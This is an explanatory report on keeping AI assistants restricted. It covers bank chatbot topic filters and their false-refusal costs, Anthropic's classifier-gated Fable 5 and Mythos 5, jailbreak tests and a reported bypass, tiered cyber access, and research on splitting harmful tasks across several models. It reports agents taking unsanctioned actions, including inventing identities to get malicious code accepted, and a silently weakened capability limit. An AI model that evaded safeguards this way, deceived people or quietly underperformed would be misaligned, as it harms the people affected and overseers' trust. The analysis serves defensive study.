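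Two simple changes to the prompt helped most models. One adds a reminder after the customer's message to follow the original instructions. The other asks the model to restate the question in its simplest form before replying, which tends to remove wording that disguises an off-topic request. The reminder raised Llama-3.3's score by 41 points and Qwen-3 (30B)'s by 27. It lowered Gemma-3's by 13, because that model then accepted only 37% of legitimate questions. In Hindi, the reminder cut the share of legitimate questions that Mistral accepted from 67% to 19%. Restating the question had a smaller effect, raising scores by up to 23 points in English, but it also made Gemma-3 worse.

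In tests by Lei and colleagues, reasoning before answering lowered Qwen-3's score at five of seven model sizes but raised it at 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. At 30 billion, the score rose from 65.1% to 88.6%. They conclude that reasoning makes a model easier to mislead, since the reasoning versions scored lower on average. However, the study used separately released reasoning models for the two sizes that improved, while at the other sizes it tested one model with reasoning switched on or off. The way a developer trains a model to reason may therefore matter more than whether it reasons.

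Lei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on 2,000 examples spread over ten assistants, which reduced Gemma-3's score by 6 points and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3's by 42. Yunis and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict these, trained a model for one fixed set of tasks, while Lei and colleagues wanted theirs to follow whatever limits a prompt might set. A bank that needs only one assistant faces a problem like Yunis and colleagues', which is easier.

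### What a 2% error rate costs

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, 2% of them off-topic. The bank installs a filter that catches 95% of the off-topic messages and wrongly refuses 2% of the on-topic ones.

- Of the 2,000 off-topic messages, the filter stops 1,900 and lets 100 through.
- Of the 98,000 legitimate messages, it refuses 1,960.

More than half of the refusals go to people with a real banking question, because legitimate messages are 49 times as common as off-topic ones, so a small error rate among them produces many wrong refusals. If only 0.5% of messages were off-topic, the same filter would refuse 2,465 messages a day, and about 81% of those refusals would be mistakes.

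The filter wrongly turns away 1,960 customers to prevent 1,900 off-topic answers, so it is worth using only if an off-topic answer harms the bank at least slightly more than a wrongful refusal does. An unwanted poem wastes a little computing and perhaps causes some embarrassment, while a customer who can't block a stolen card may lose money. The bank could reduce this harm by passing refused customers to a person, or by blocking only messages that are very likely to be off-topic. With a wrongful refusal rate of 0.2%, the filter would turn away 196 customers.

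Adding a second filter lets fewer off-topic messages through but blocks more legitimate ones. If the two filters have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, only 5 off-topic messages get past both, and together they refuse about 3,880 legitimate ones.

OffTopicEval's score gives equal weight to accepting legitimate questions and refusing off-topic ones, which suits a comparison of models better than it suits this bank. At the rates in the study, Mistral, the best of the six open models in the table, would turn away about 26,000 of the bank's customers a day. The reminder that raised Llama-3.3's score so much would prevent about 570 off-topic answers a day, if all the off-topic questions were plain ones, but it would also turn away about 1,300 more customers. These figures are rough because real customers' questions are less clear than the test's, which GPT-5 drafted and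 three people checked.

A filter's error rate can also understate the chance that someone who keeps trying will get through. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give better than even odds of at least one success, and 45 give about 90%. Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same message again may get the same result, but someone who learns from each refusal can do better than these odds. The same arithmetic applies to safety classifiers on the strongest models, where each miss could do much more harm.

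### The right subject and the wrong task

All of these calculations assume that a message is either on the subject or off it, but some requests are hard to classify. A customer might ask a bank's assistant to write a program that calculates mortgage repayments. A filter that checks whether messages concern banking should let this through, and the assistant would then be writing software. Other customers might want help with a letter to their landlord about a late payment, or with a homework question on compound interest, which the assistant must also be able to explain to savers.

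The bank could have the filter judge the task as well as the subject, so that the chatbot could explain products but not write programs or letters. The hard part would then be deciding which tasks to allow. Employees of the same bank might well disagree about whether a letter disputing a card payment is part of the service, and the filter can't apply a rule more exactly than the bank has written it.

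Fixed replies avoid the problem the same way a tight schema does. If the assistant can only choose among 200 replies that the bank has written, no customer can get it to write a program. But it is then as rigid as the older chatbots. A bank could compromise by using fixed replies for fees, refunds and complaints and letting the model write the rest, but customers could then reach the model's wider abilities through the free text.

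Restricting a chatbot to one subject also doesn't prevent wrong answers on that subject. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024, the airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after his flight. The airline refused his claim, and the tribunal held it liable, according to *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the law of customer-service chatbots. A topic filter would not have stopped the wrong answer, because the chatbot was meant to answer that kind of question.

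Lei and colleagues cite this case as an example of the costly failures that off-topic answers may be an early sign of. They argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control, and that its other safeguards may fail too. The collapse in refusals after a first mistake gives this some support, but it concerns only further off-topic questions. The study didn't measure whether models that stray are also worse at stating refund rules. CX Foundation takes the milder view that incidents like Chipotle's are at most embarrassing unless they involve prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. Most conversations with a bank's chatbot involve at least one of these.

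The retrieval step is supposed to keep such answers accurate by giving the model the bank's own documents, but it can fail when a document is on the right subject and doesn't contain the answer. If a customer asks about the fee for a cash withdrawal in Japan, for example, the search might return a page about foreign card payments that never mentions withdrawals. The best reply is to say that the page doesn't answer the question, but the model may make up a plausible fee instead. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, built a test from this kind of question. They had a model extract the claims from 2,000 news articles, replace some with invented ones, and turn the invented claims into questions that the article seems to cover but doesn't. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on about 95% of a sample.

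NeMo Guardrails can check this by having a model judge whether the retrieved text supports the reply. In Rebedea and colleagues' 2023 test, two OpenAI models of the time judged about 80% of cases correctly. Today's models probably do better, but the check still relies on one model judging another's answer. For something like the withdrawal fee, which the bank already keeps in a table, it is safer to have ordinary software look up the number and put it in the reply.

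## Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: one model, two levels of access

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safety classifiers that intercept requests in a few fields to keep the public from abilities Anthropic considered dangerous. These classifiers are the same general kind of filter that a bank might use to keep a chatbot on topic, but missing a request could do more harm. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

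In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model in this class, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect critical software. It said then that it hoped to open such models to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse, and by June it considered its safeguards strong enough. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and differ only in what Anthropic lets customers do with them.

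Outsiders usually have to guess what a restricted model could do without its restrictions. For Fable 5, they can see this directly in Mythos 5, because Fable 5 has the latent capability to do anything Mythos 5 can do.

### What happens to a flagged request

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers check for potentially harmful requests and for harmful text in the model's replies. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model).

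When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. A false alarm therefore inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, which makes it easier for Anthropic to set the classifiers cautiously. It also means that someone using Fable 5 in a forbidden field can get at least the help that Opus 4.8 gives under its own safeguards.

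Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that in all other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That average covers large differences between users. A novelist might never see the notice, while a microbiologist might see it every day. The figure also counts harmful and harmless sessions together. Few users mean harm, so most handovers probably affect harmless sessions, just as most refusals by the bank's topic filter went to people with real banking questions.

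A classifier can also miss an attacker who spreads a task over many innocent-looking requests. Partly for this reason, Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength to be stored for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. Its staff can then look for patterns across requests, study new ways around the safeguards and find false alarms. Anthropic says it won't train models on this data, that it logs every time a person looks at it, and that it deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Some business customers dislike having their data stored, and Anthropic concedes that the policy hurts it somewhat with customers. Storage helps Anthropic notice misuse afterwards and close the account, but it doesn't block anything by itself.

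### What the launch tests measured

Anthropic ran its cybersecurity evaluations on Fable 5 with the classifiers on, and the model made no progress on any task. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards, and Anthropic set the system to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8 as the real product does. The result is good evidence that the classifiers detect openly stated hacking tasks, but it doesn't show how well they detect disguised ones or how far a customer would get with Opus 4.8's answers.

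Other tests did involve jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour instead of a single answer. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and they found no universal one in over 1,000 hours. A team of ten working full time would spend 1,000 hours in only two and a half weeks. Anthropic later put the total for all testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, at thousands of hours. The institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief first round of testing.

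An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The partner found Fable 5's safeguards the most robust it had tested. But a developer can prepare for public techniques, and a real attacker can keep trying after the first refusal.

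Anthropic's own test came closer to that situation. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a short offensive task, and it restarted or went back a few steps whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic says it has seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks. This wording suggests that some attacks on the simple tasks succeeded.

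Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Why the gate covers most of biology

Anthropic's older classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened them so that most requests about biology and chemistry go to Opus 4.8. It did so partly because Fable 5 had an ability that Anthropic had not trained it to have.

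In the test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. The test used unpublished variants from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Through biological reasoning alone, Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat sophisticated protein language models, which are specialised systems trained on large collections of protein sequences. Shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, so the result is a long way from designing a virus. But the skill is useful for more than gene therapy, and could eventually help someone make a dangerous virus.

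A classifier that blocks a list of dangerous questions has the same weakness as the deny lists that Chen and Lin studied. This was tolerable while developers had a fair idea of what a model could do in biology. But if a model can develop abilities nobody trained it for, the list may leave out the ability that matters, and the developer may not find out until after release. Blocking all biology requests avoids this problem, because the classifier only has to recognise the subject.

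The restrictions on Fable 5 also limit legitimate researchers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, given protein-design software and no human help, produced strong drug-design candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of its Opus models about 80% of the time. People who use Fable 5 for biology get little of this capability. At launch, Anthropic planned a programme that would lift the biology classifiers for a small number of researchers while keeping the cybersecurity ones.

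Anthropic has found it easier to separate activities within cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing, and searches for flaws in programs available only in compiled form. Users can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in source code they own. These distinctions depend partly on facts a classifier can't detect, such as who owns the code.

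### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on helping people build advanced language models. Anthropic mentioned it in the system card, its report on the model's tests and risks. According to Willison (2026), the system would identify such requests and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user.

AI researchers objected strongly. Anthropic first defended the policy, saying that enforcing it through safeguards avoids speeding up those most willing to break its terms, Fortune (2026) reported. Within about two days of the launch, it promised to make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, warning that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the whole category. According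 to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, some critics suspected that Anthropic wanted to keep its models from helping competitors, though the company cited concerns about accelerated AI development.

One argument for hiding a limit is that an attacker who sees a block learns that the attempt failed, and the automated attacks in *AutoDojo* needed no feedback beyond a count of successes. An attacker who can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best work learns much less.

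With a hidden limit, an honest researcher whose request set off the classifier by mistake would get poor advice and have no reason to distrust it. Independent testers would underestimate what the model can do, because they couldn't tell the limit from a lack of ability. A visible handover to Opus 4.8 at least lets testers discard the affected answers.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order was an export control, a legal measure that restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in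 real time, so it switched off both models for every customer.

A company can treat customers differently only based on facts it has checked about them. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to the organisations in Project Glasswing because it knew which ones they were. It didn't know which of Fable 5's users were American, so everyone lost access to that model because of an order that concerned foreigners.

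Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic tested other models to see what the bypass had added. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of Mythos 5's distinctive abilities and that the work involved was routine for defenders.

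In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

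There is still a case for caution. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows how much harm this bypass could do, but an official might worry more about the next one. The classifiers were supposed to make it safe to sell a Mythos-class model to the public, and within three days of the launch the government had a report of someone getting past them. That is more worrying the closer the bypass came to the abilities Anthropic most wanted to block.

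Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders ask for. They also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets a little way past the classifiers reaches only something in this band. Anthropic made the band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It says that every jailbreak reported by the end of June reached only requests inside the band or slightly beyond it, among the ambiguous ones, and came nowhere near the clearly harmful ones.

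If the Amazon report contained nothing worse than Anthropic describes, switching off the models was a disproportionate response. But that description comes from the company whose product the order had stopped. The outside view closest to the government's comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested the old and the new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Their praise for the classifiers doesn't settle whether the order was justified.

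On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained against the reported technique and that blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gives no such rate for techniques that nobody has reported. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging.

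The episode also showed that companies and governments had no common way to say how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began to draft a scale with four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

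By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on how much it adds to existing tools and how many tasks it unlocks. Anthropic has asked for criticism of the draft and seems likely to get some, because developers who helped write the scale would also use it to judge failures of their own products.

### Access for verified defenders

Blocking most security work hinders the people who protect computers. Members of Project Glasswing used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October, and reviewers have rated more than 33,000 of the total critical or high in severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports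 that Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The counts come from a survey of some of the partners, who didn't all classify their findings the same way, so they could be too high or too low. Finding even a fraction of these vulnerabilities would be a large benefit, and Fable 5's customers couldn't have done it.

Anthropic has opened this ability to more people in stages. In August, it let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). On 6 October, it merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given approved security teams looser safeguards on weaker models. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which all include Anthropic's strongest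 models but differ in how much the classifiers block.

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model had five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards. The figure for no safeguards comes from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), which treats it as equivalent to the highest tier.

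| Access | Who can have it | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Anyone | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access, for work such as analysing malware and checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | 46 of 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | Organisations only | 0 of 50 | 34 (68%) |
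| No safeguards, comparable to Specialized Access for testing power grids and similar systems | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government | None | 67.6% |

Neither Help Net Security nor ETV Bharat mentions any attempt to evade the safeguards. Every unapproved trial ended at the first prompt, which also suggests that nobody disguised the request. The zero in the top row is therefore evidence only about people who ask openly. Even for them, 50 failures in 50 trials are consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%, and the trials covered only ten different challenges.

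The four successes under Defense Access are harder to interpret. The classifiers may have missed four attacks, or one of the challenges may have been solvable with the kind of work the tier allows. Someone would have to check which challenges were solved to find out.

Red Team Access made no measurable difference to Opus 5.5's performance on this benchmark. Its classifiers still block actions such as deploying ransomware (which locks victims' files until they pay) and testing high-risk safety systems, but they don't weaken the model in ordinary simulated attacks. This tier's safety therefore has to come from how Anthropic chooses and monitors its customers.

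### Where OpenAI puts the restriction

OpenAI also sells different levels of cyber ability to different customers. For GPT-5.5, it offered standard safeguards to everyone, more precise safeguards to verified defenders, and a more permissive version called GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing. It kept a similar structure for GPT-5.6, the generation before GPT-6 Astra, and measured the share of advanced security requests each version completed. Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* reports 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% for Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer such requests. OpenAI offers Sol without those guardrails through its Daybreak Blue programme, and GPT-5.6-Cyber only through the more restricted Daybreak Red.

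Removing the checks around Sol changed almost nothing, because the model's training still led it to refuse. For Opus 5.5, changing the safeguards was enough to raise successes from 0 to 34 in 50. The two benchmarks measure different things and their percentages aren't comparable, but the results suggest that the companies rely on different parts of the system. An attacker who defeats Sol's outer checks still has to get past the model's own refusals. The drawback is that OpenAI has to train and maintain a separate version for its most trusted customers. Sol's refusals don't mean that it lacks the skills, since the main change OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6-Cyber is training to refuse less.

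Whichever method a company uses, an approved customer's agent may still do things the customer didn't ask for. Digital Trends reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested agents after giving them internet access and turning off the companies' cyber classifiers. In 122 runs, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

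### Identity checks and shared keys

Once the classifiers are off, a lot depends on who the customer is. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also provide evidence of real security work, such as a testing accreditation, and attest that it checks its employees' backgrounds and controls the devices they use.

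These checks make it hard for a stranger to get access through a fake security company, but they can't establish how a genuine employee will later use that access or whether someone else is using the employee's account. Anthropic requires data storage in the programme so that it can watch for such misuse, although customers already exempt from storage for its strongest models remain exempt.

Shared credentials are the more ordinary problem. Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who has a copy. Developers paste keys into scripts and pass them to colleagues, and thieves look for them in published code. Anyone who obtained an approved customer's key would get that customer's looser safeguards without being checked by Anthropic. Anthropic therefore makes keys under Defense Access expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will accept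 no keys for that tier. It already requires Red Team and Specialized Access customers to switch off API keys in its developer console. Anthropic recommends that programs instead prove their identity each time and receive a temporary credential.

The two upper tiers also limit how many people can have access, to 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. A company that exceeds its limit in the developer console loses that access everywhere until it is back below the limit. Defense Access has no limit by default, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

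An approved company could also pass on its access by building a product. If it built a chatbot like Chipotle's Pepper on a model with loose safeguards, anyone who could get the chatbot to leave its subject could also use the abilities those safeguards allow. In October, Anthropic accepted applications only for services in which the approved company's own staff used the model and customers received a finished report or repair. By December, when the programme also covered a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was also accepting products for defensive work, provided that customers couldn't direct the model or see its raw output. It still didn't accept products in which customers write their own prompts.

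Anthropic warns approved customers that classifiers may still block work their tier allows. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology safeguards still apply to a security researcher at a drug company. Legitimate customers also have to wait for approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but by December heavy demand was delaying the Red Team reviews.

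Some defenders will not get access at all. According to the October edition of the same help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic decides whether to refuse an organisation partly by considering the laws of the country where it operates, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A hospital's security team might be refused because it operates in a country where someone could force it to hand over access, even if it has done nothing wrong.

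Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this arrangement a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because two AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. The US government also takes part in the decision at the highest tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Applicants it rejects may reapply after seven days.

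## Several restricted services used together

Suppose a publisher's service only translates text from any language into English, and a news company's service only summarises English text. Neither service alone will summarise a Finnish article. But a reader can get a summary by pasting the article into the translator and the translation into the summariser, without breaking either service's rules.

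The reader copies the text from one website to the other, so no tool allowlist or permission check applies to the transfer. Limiting each service does not limit what people can build by passing one service's output to another. Drexler relied on this, because he envisioned many narrow services together doing almost everything people want done. The translator's own reachable capability hasn't changed, but what its users can do with it depends on which other services exist. Ten services can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a company normally tests only its own services.

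Some services combine more easily than others. The translator returns free text, which almost any other language service can take as input. A service that only labels recipes as vegetarian or not passes very little information to the next service.

Combining services can also reduce accuracy. The summariser never receives the Finnish original, so it repeats any mistake in the translation. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measured losses of this kind when several calls to a language model share one task. On a set of mathematics problems, three open-weight models from 2026 lost between 10 and 37 percentage points of accuracy, with an average loss of 23. Three earlier models lost 34 on average. A combination will therefore usually do worse than a single model that is able and willing to do the whole job. It becomes attractive when there is no such model, which is often the case for harmful tasks.

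### Hard harmless steps and easy harmful ones

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports an early experiment on this kind of misuse. It starts from the observation that many harmful tasks have a hard but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. Someone with access to two models can give the hard part to a strong model with good safeguards, which would refuse the harmful part, and the harmful part to a weak model with few safeguards, which couldn't do the hard part.

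Jones and colleagues define an adversary who has a set of models and a test that decides whether an output achieves the harmful goal. At each turn, the adversary looks at everything so far, chooses a model and writes it a prompt. The adversary wins if an output passes the test within a fixed number of turns. Developers usually test the case where the set contains only one model before a release. Jones and colleagues assume the adversary wants to automate the work or needs something beyond human ability, because a person who could do the whole task alone would otherwise gain nothing from the models.

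"Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models" describes two ways to divide a task between a weak model and a strong one. In manual decomposition, a person chooses the split. In automated decomposition, used for tasks that are hard to split by hand, the weak model writes harmless problems related to the task, the strong model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as examples.

"Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models" tested manual decomposition on code with a deliberate security flaw and on sexually explicit images, and automated decomposition on hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. For the two code areas, the table shows the model pairs that gained most, and for images it shows the average over three sets of prompts. The weak model's figure is the better of its results from a single attempt and from doing every step itself.

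| Task area | Models | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate flaw | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Explicit images | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 6.0% | 0.3% | 32.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

The tweets had to lower a simulated voter's opinion of a politician. Using the models together worked better than using either one alone, by 5 points when the tweets targeted one simulated voter and by 33 points when they had to work on two at once.

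Letting the weak model do all the steps helped little or not at all, so the gains came from combining models rather than from splitting the task. When used alone, the strong models failed mostly because they refused, and the weak ones mostly because they lacked the skill. Success generally rose when either model was stronger, but some pairs gained little. On the code task, Mixtral's success rate was 25.3% alone and 31.3% with Claude 3 Opus.

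The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because GPT-4 judged the code and scripts and played the voters, and another model wrote many of the tasks. Jones and colleagues made little effort to jailbreak the strong models, and accept that a good jailbreak might have done better on some tasks. But a developer can hope to fix a jailbreak, while the strong models here did only what their developers intended. They add that even a model that can only explain information, for instance by summarising a server's logs, could help an attacker by preparing difficult material for a weaker model. So narrowing a service doesn't necessarily make it useless to an attacker who combines it with others.

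### Why a check on each reply cannot limit the total

A year earlier, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had explained why filters can't solve this problem. They describe a filter as a function f that works on one text at a time:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and a permitted text x′ otherwise

An output filter can replace any forbidden text with a permitted one, such as a refusal, so that every reply the user receives is permitted. But a forbidden text can be made of permitted pieces. A user can request each piece in a separate conversation and assemble them elsewhere, so the filter never receives the whole text. The company can't forbid every possible piece, because pieces can be as small as single letters, which permitted texts also use.

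Suppose a museum hides a prize for a treasure hunt and filters out any chatbot reply that names a place. A visitor can still ask yes/no questions, such as whether the prize is upstairs or in the east wing. Twenty answers are enough to pick out one place among 1,048,576. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a filter that allows even two different replies can let any text through over enough conversations. Their result assumes that the model follows the user's instructions and that nothing restricts the questions.

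*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the argument, is more open about the argument's practical limits. The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. For example, someone who can get only single letters from a model would have to know the forbidden text already. The paper therefore treats the practical risk as something to assess case by case.

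It also describes a solution in which the company allows only questions and replies it has approved in advance and checks every combination of them. The checking could take an unreasonable amount of work, because the bank's 200 fixed replies from the earlier example make about 2.5 billion different sets of five.

### What a guarantee would cost

If filtering texts can't limit the total, a provider could try to limit information instead. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, worked out how. They distinguish a security adversary, who tries to force a forbidden reply out of the model, from an inferential adversary, who only wants to learn something forbidden from whatever replies the model gives. For a question with one right answer, they measure what the second kind gains as

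leakage = p′ × log(p′ / p)

where p is the adversary's confidence in the right answer before using the model and p′ the confidence afterwards. The factor p′ in front makes the measure reflect how sure the adversary ends up. A rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 1.98 with natural logarithms, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is also ninefold, counts as 0.02.

In one experiment, a small model questioned a larger one that had a safety filter on its inputs and outputs. Splitting forbidden multiple-choice questions into smaller ones leaked 1.5 to 2.4 times as much information as an automated jailbreak did, and set off the filter less often. The difference in one of the four comparisons behind these figures could easily be due to chance.

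They then define a guarantee. A mechanism provides (k, ε)-information censorship if no adversary in a given class can expect to gain more than ε from any k questions. A provider can build this up from a guarantee on single replies, because if each reply leaks at most ε, then

total leakage over k replies ≤ kε + D

where D accounts for replies that reveal more together than they do separately. D is zero if the replies are independent in the right sense.

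One mechanism that meets such a limit gives the model's real answer with probability t and a blank one otherwise, with

t = min(ε / L, 1)

Here L is the most that any single reply could leak. Suppose L is 0.5 and the provider wants to leak at most 1 in total over 100 questions. If D is zero, each reply may leak 0.01, so t is 0.02 and the service answers one question in 50. Honest users lose 98% of the service's usefulness wherever the mechanism applies.

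Glukhov and colleagues prove a related limit for every mechanism of this kind. An honest user can learn at most ε plus an amount that depends on how much their question differs from the forbidden one. A microbiologist could therefore lose nearly all the information they want, while a cook asking about leeks should lose little. Fable 5's biology classifiers cause similar losses for people like the microbiologist, but provide no guarantee.

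The guarantee is also hard to apply, because the provider would have to know the forbidden questions, what adversaries already believe, the worst possible reply and how many questions each person can ask. Glukhov and colleagues offer it mainly as a change of aim, by analogy with privacy research. Organisations once removed names from datasets before release, but researchers still identified people by combining the remaining details. Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a release can reveal about any one person, was a response to that failure.

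### Models from 2025

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, repeated the experiment with stronger models and harder questions. They wanted questions that weak models get wrong, well-guarded models refuse, and strong models without such safeguards can answer. Only 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates met all three criteria, along with some on cybersecurity. The table shows how often an adversary with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the biology questions correctly by using each strong model. The jailbreak column gives the result for the best of four methods.

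| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

GPT-5, the newest model in the table, resisted jailbreaks far better than the others, but splitting the questions into smaller ones still got the right answer about half the time. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the smaller questions. Better refusals reduced the adversary's success, but splitting was still by far the most effective method.

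The benefit seems to have come from the strong model's knowledge. When the strong model would answer a question directly, splitting the question gave worse results than asking it whole, as one would expect from the losses in *The Decomposition Tax*.

These percentages overstate the danger in some ways. The questions are multiple choice, so guesses are sometimes right, and the answers counted as correct are those on which several strong models agreed. Picking the correct option is also much easier than doing harm in a laboratory. The study included no model with classifiers as broad as Fable 5's, which would probably have diverted many of the smaller questions too.

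### Watching a sequence of requests

Because no single request reveals the adversary, providers can examine many requests together. A sequence monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a series of requests or actions and flags them if they are harmful in combination.

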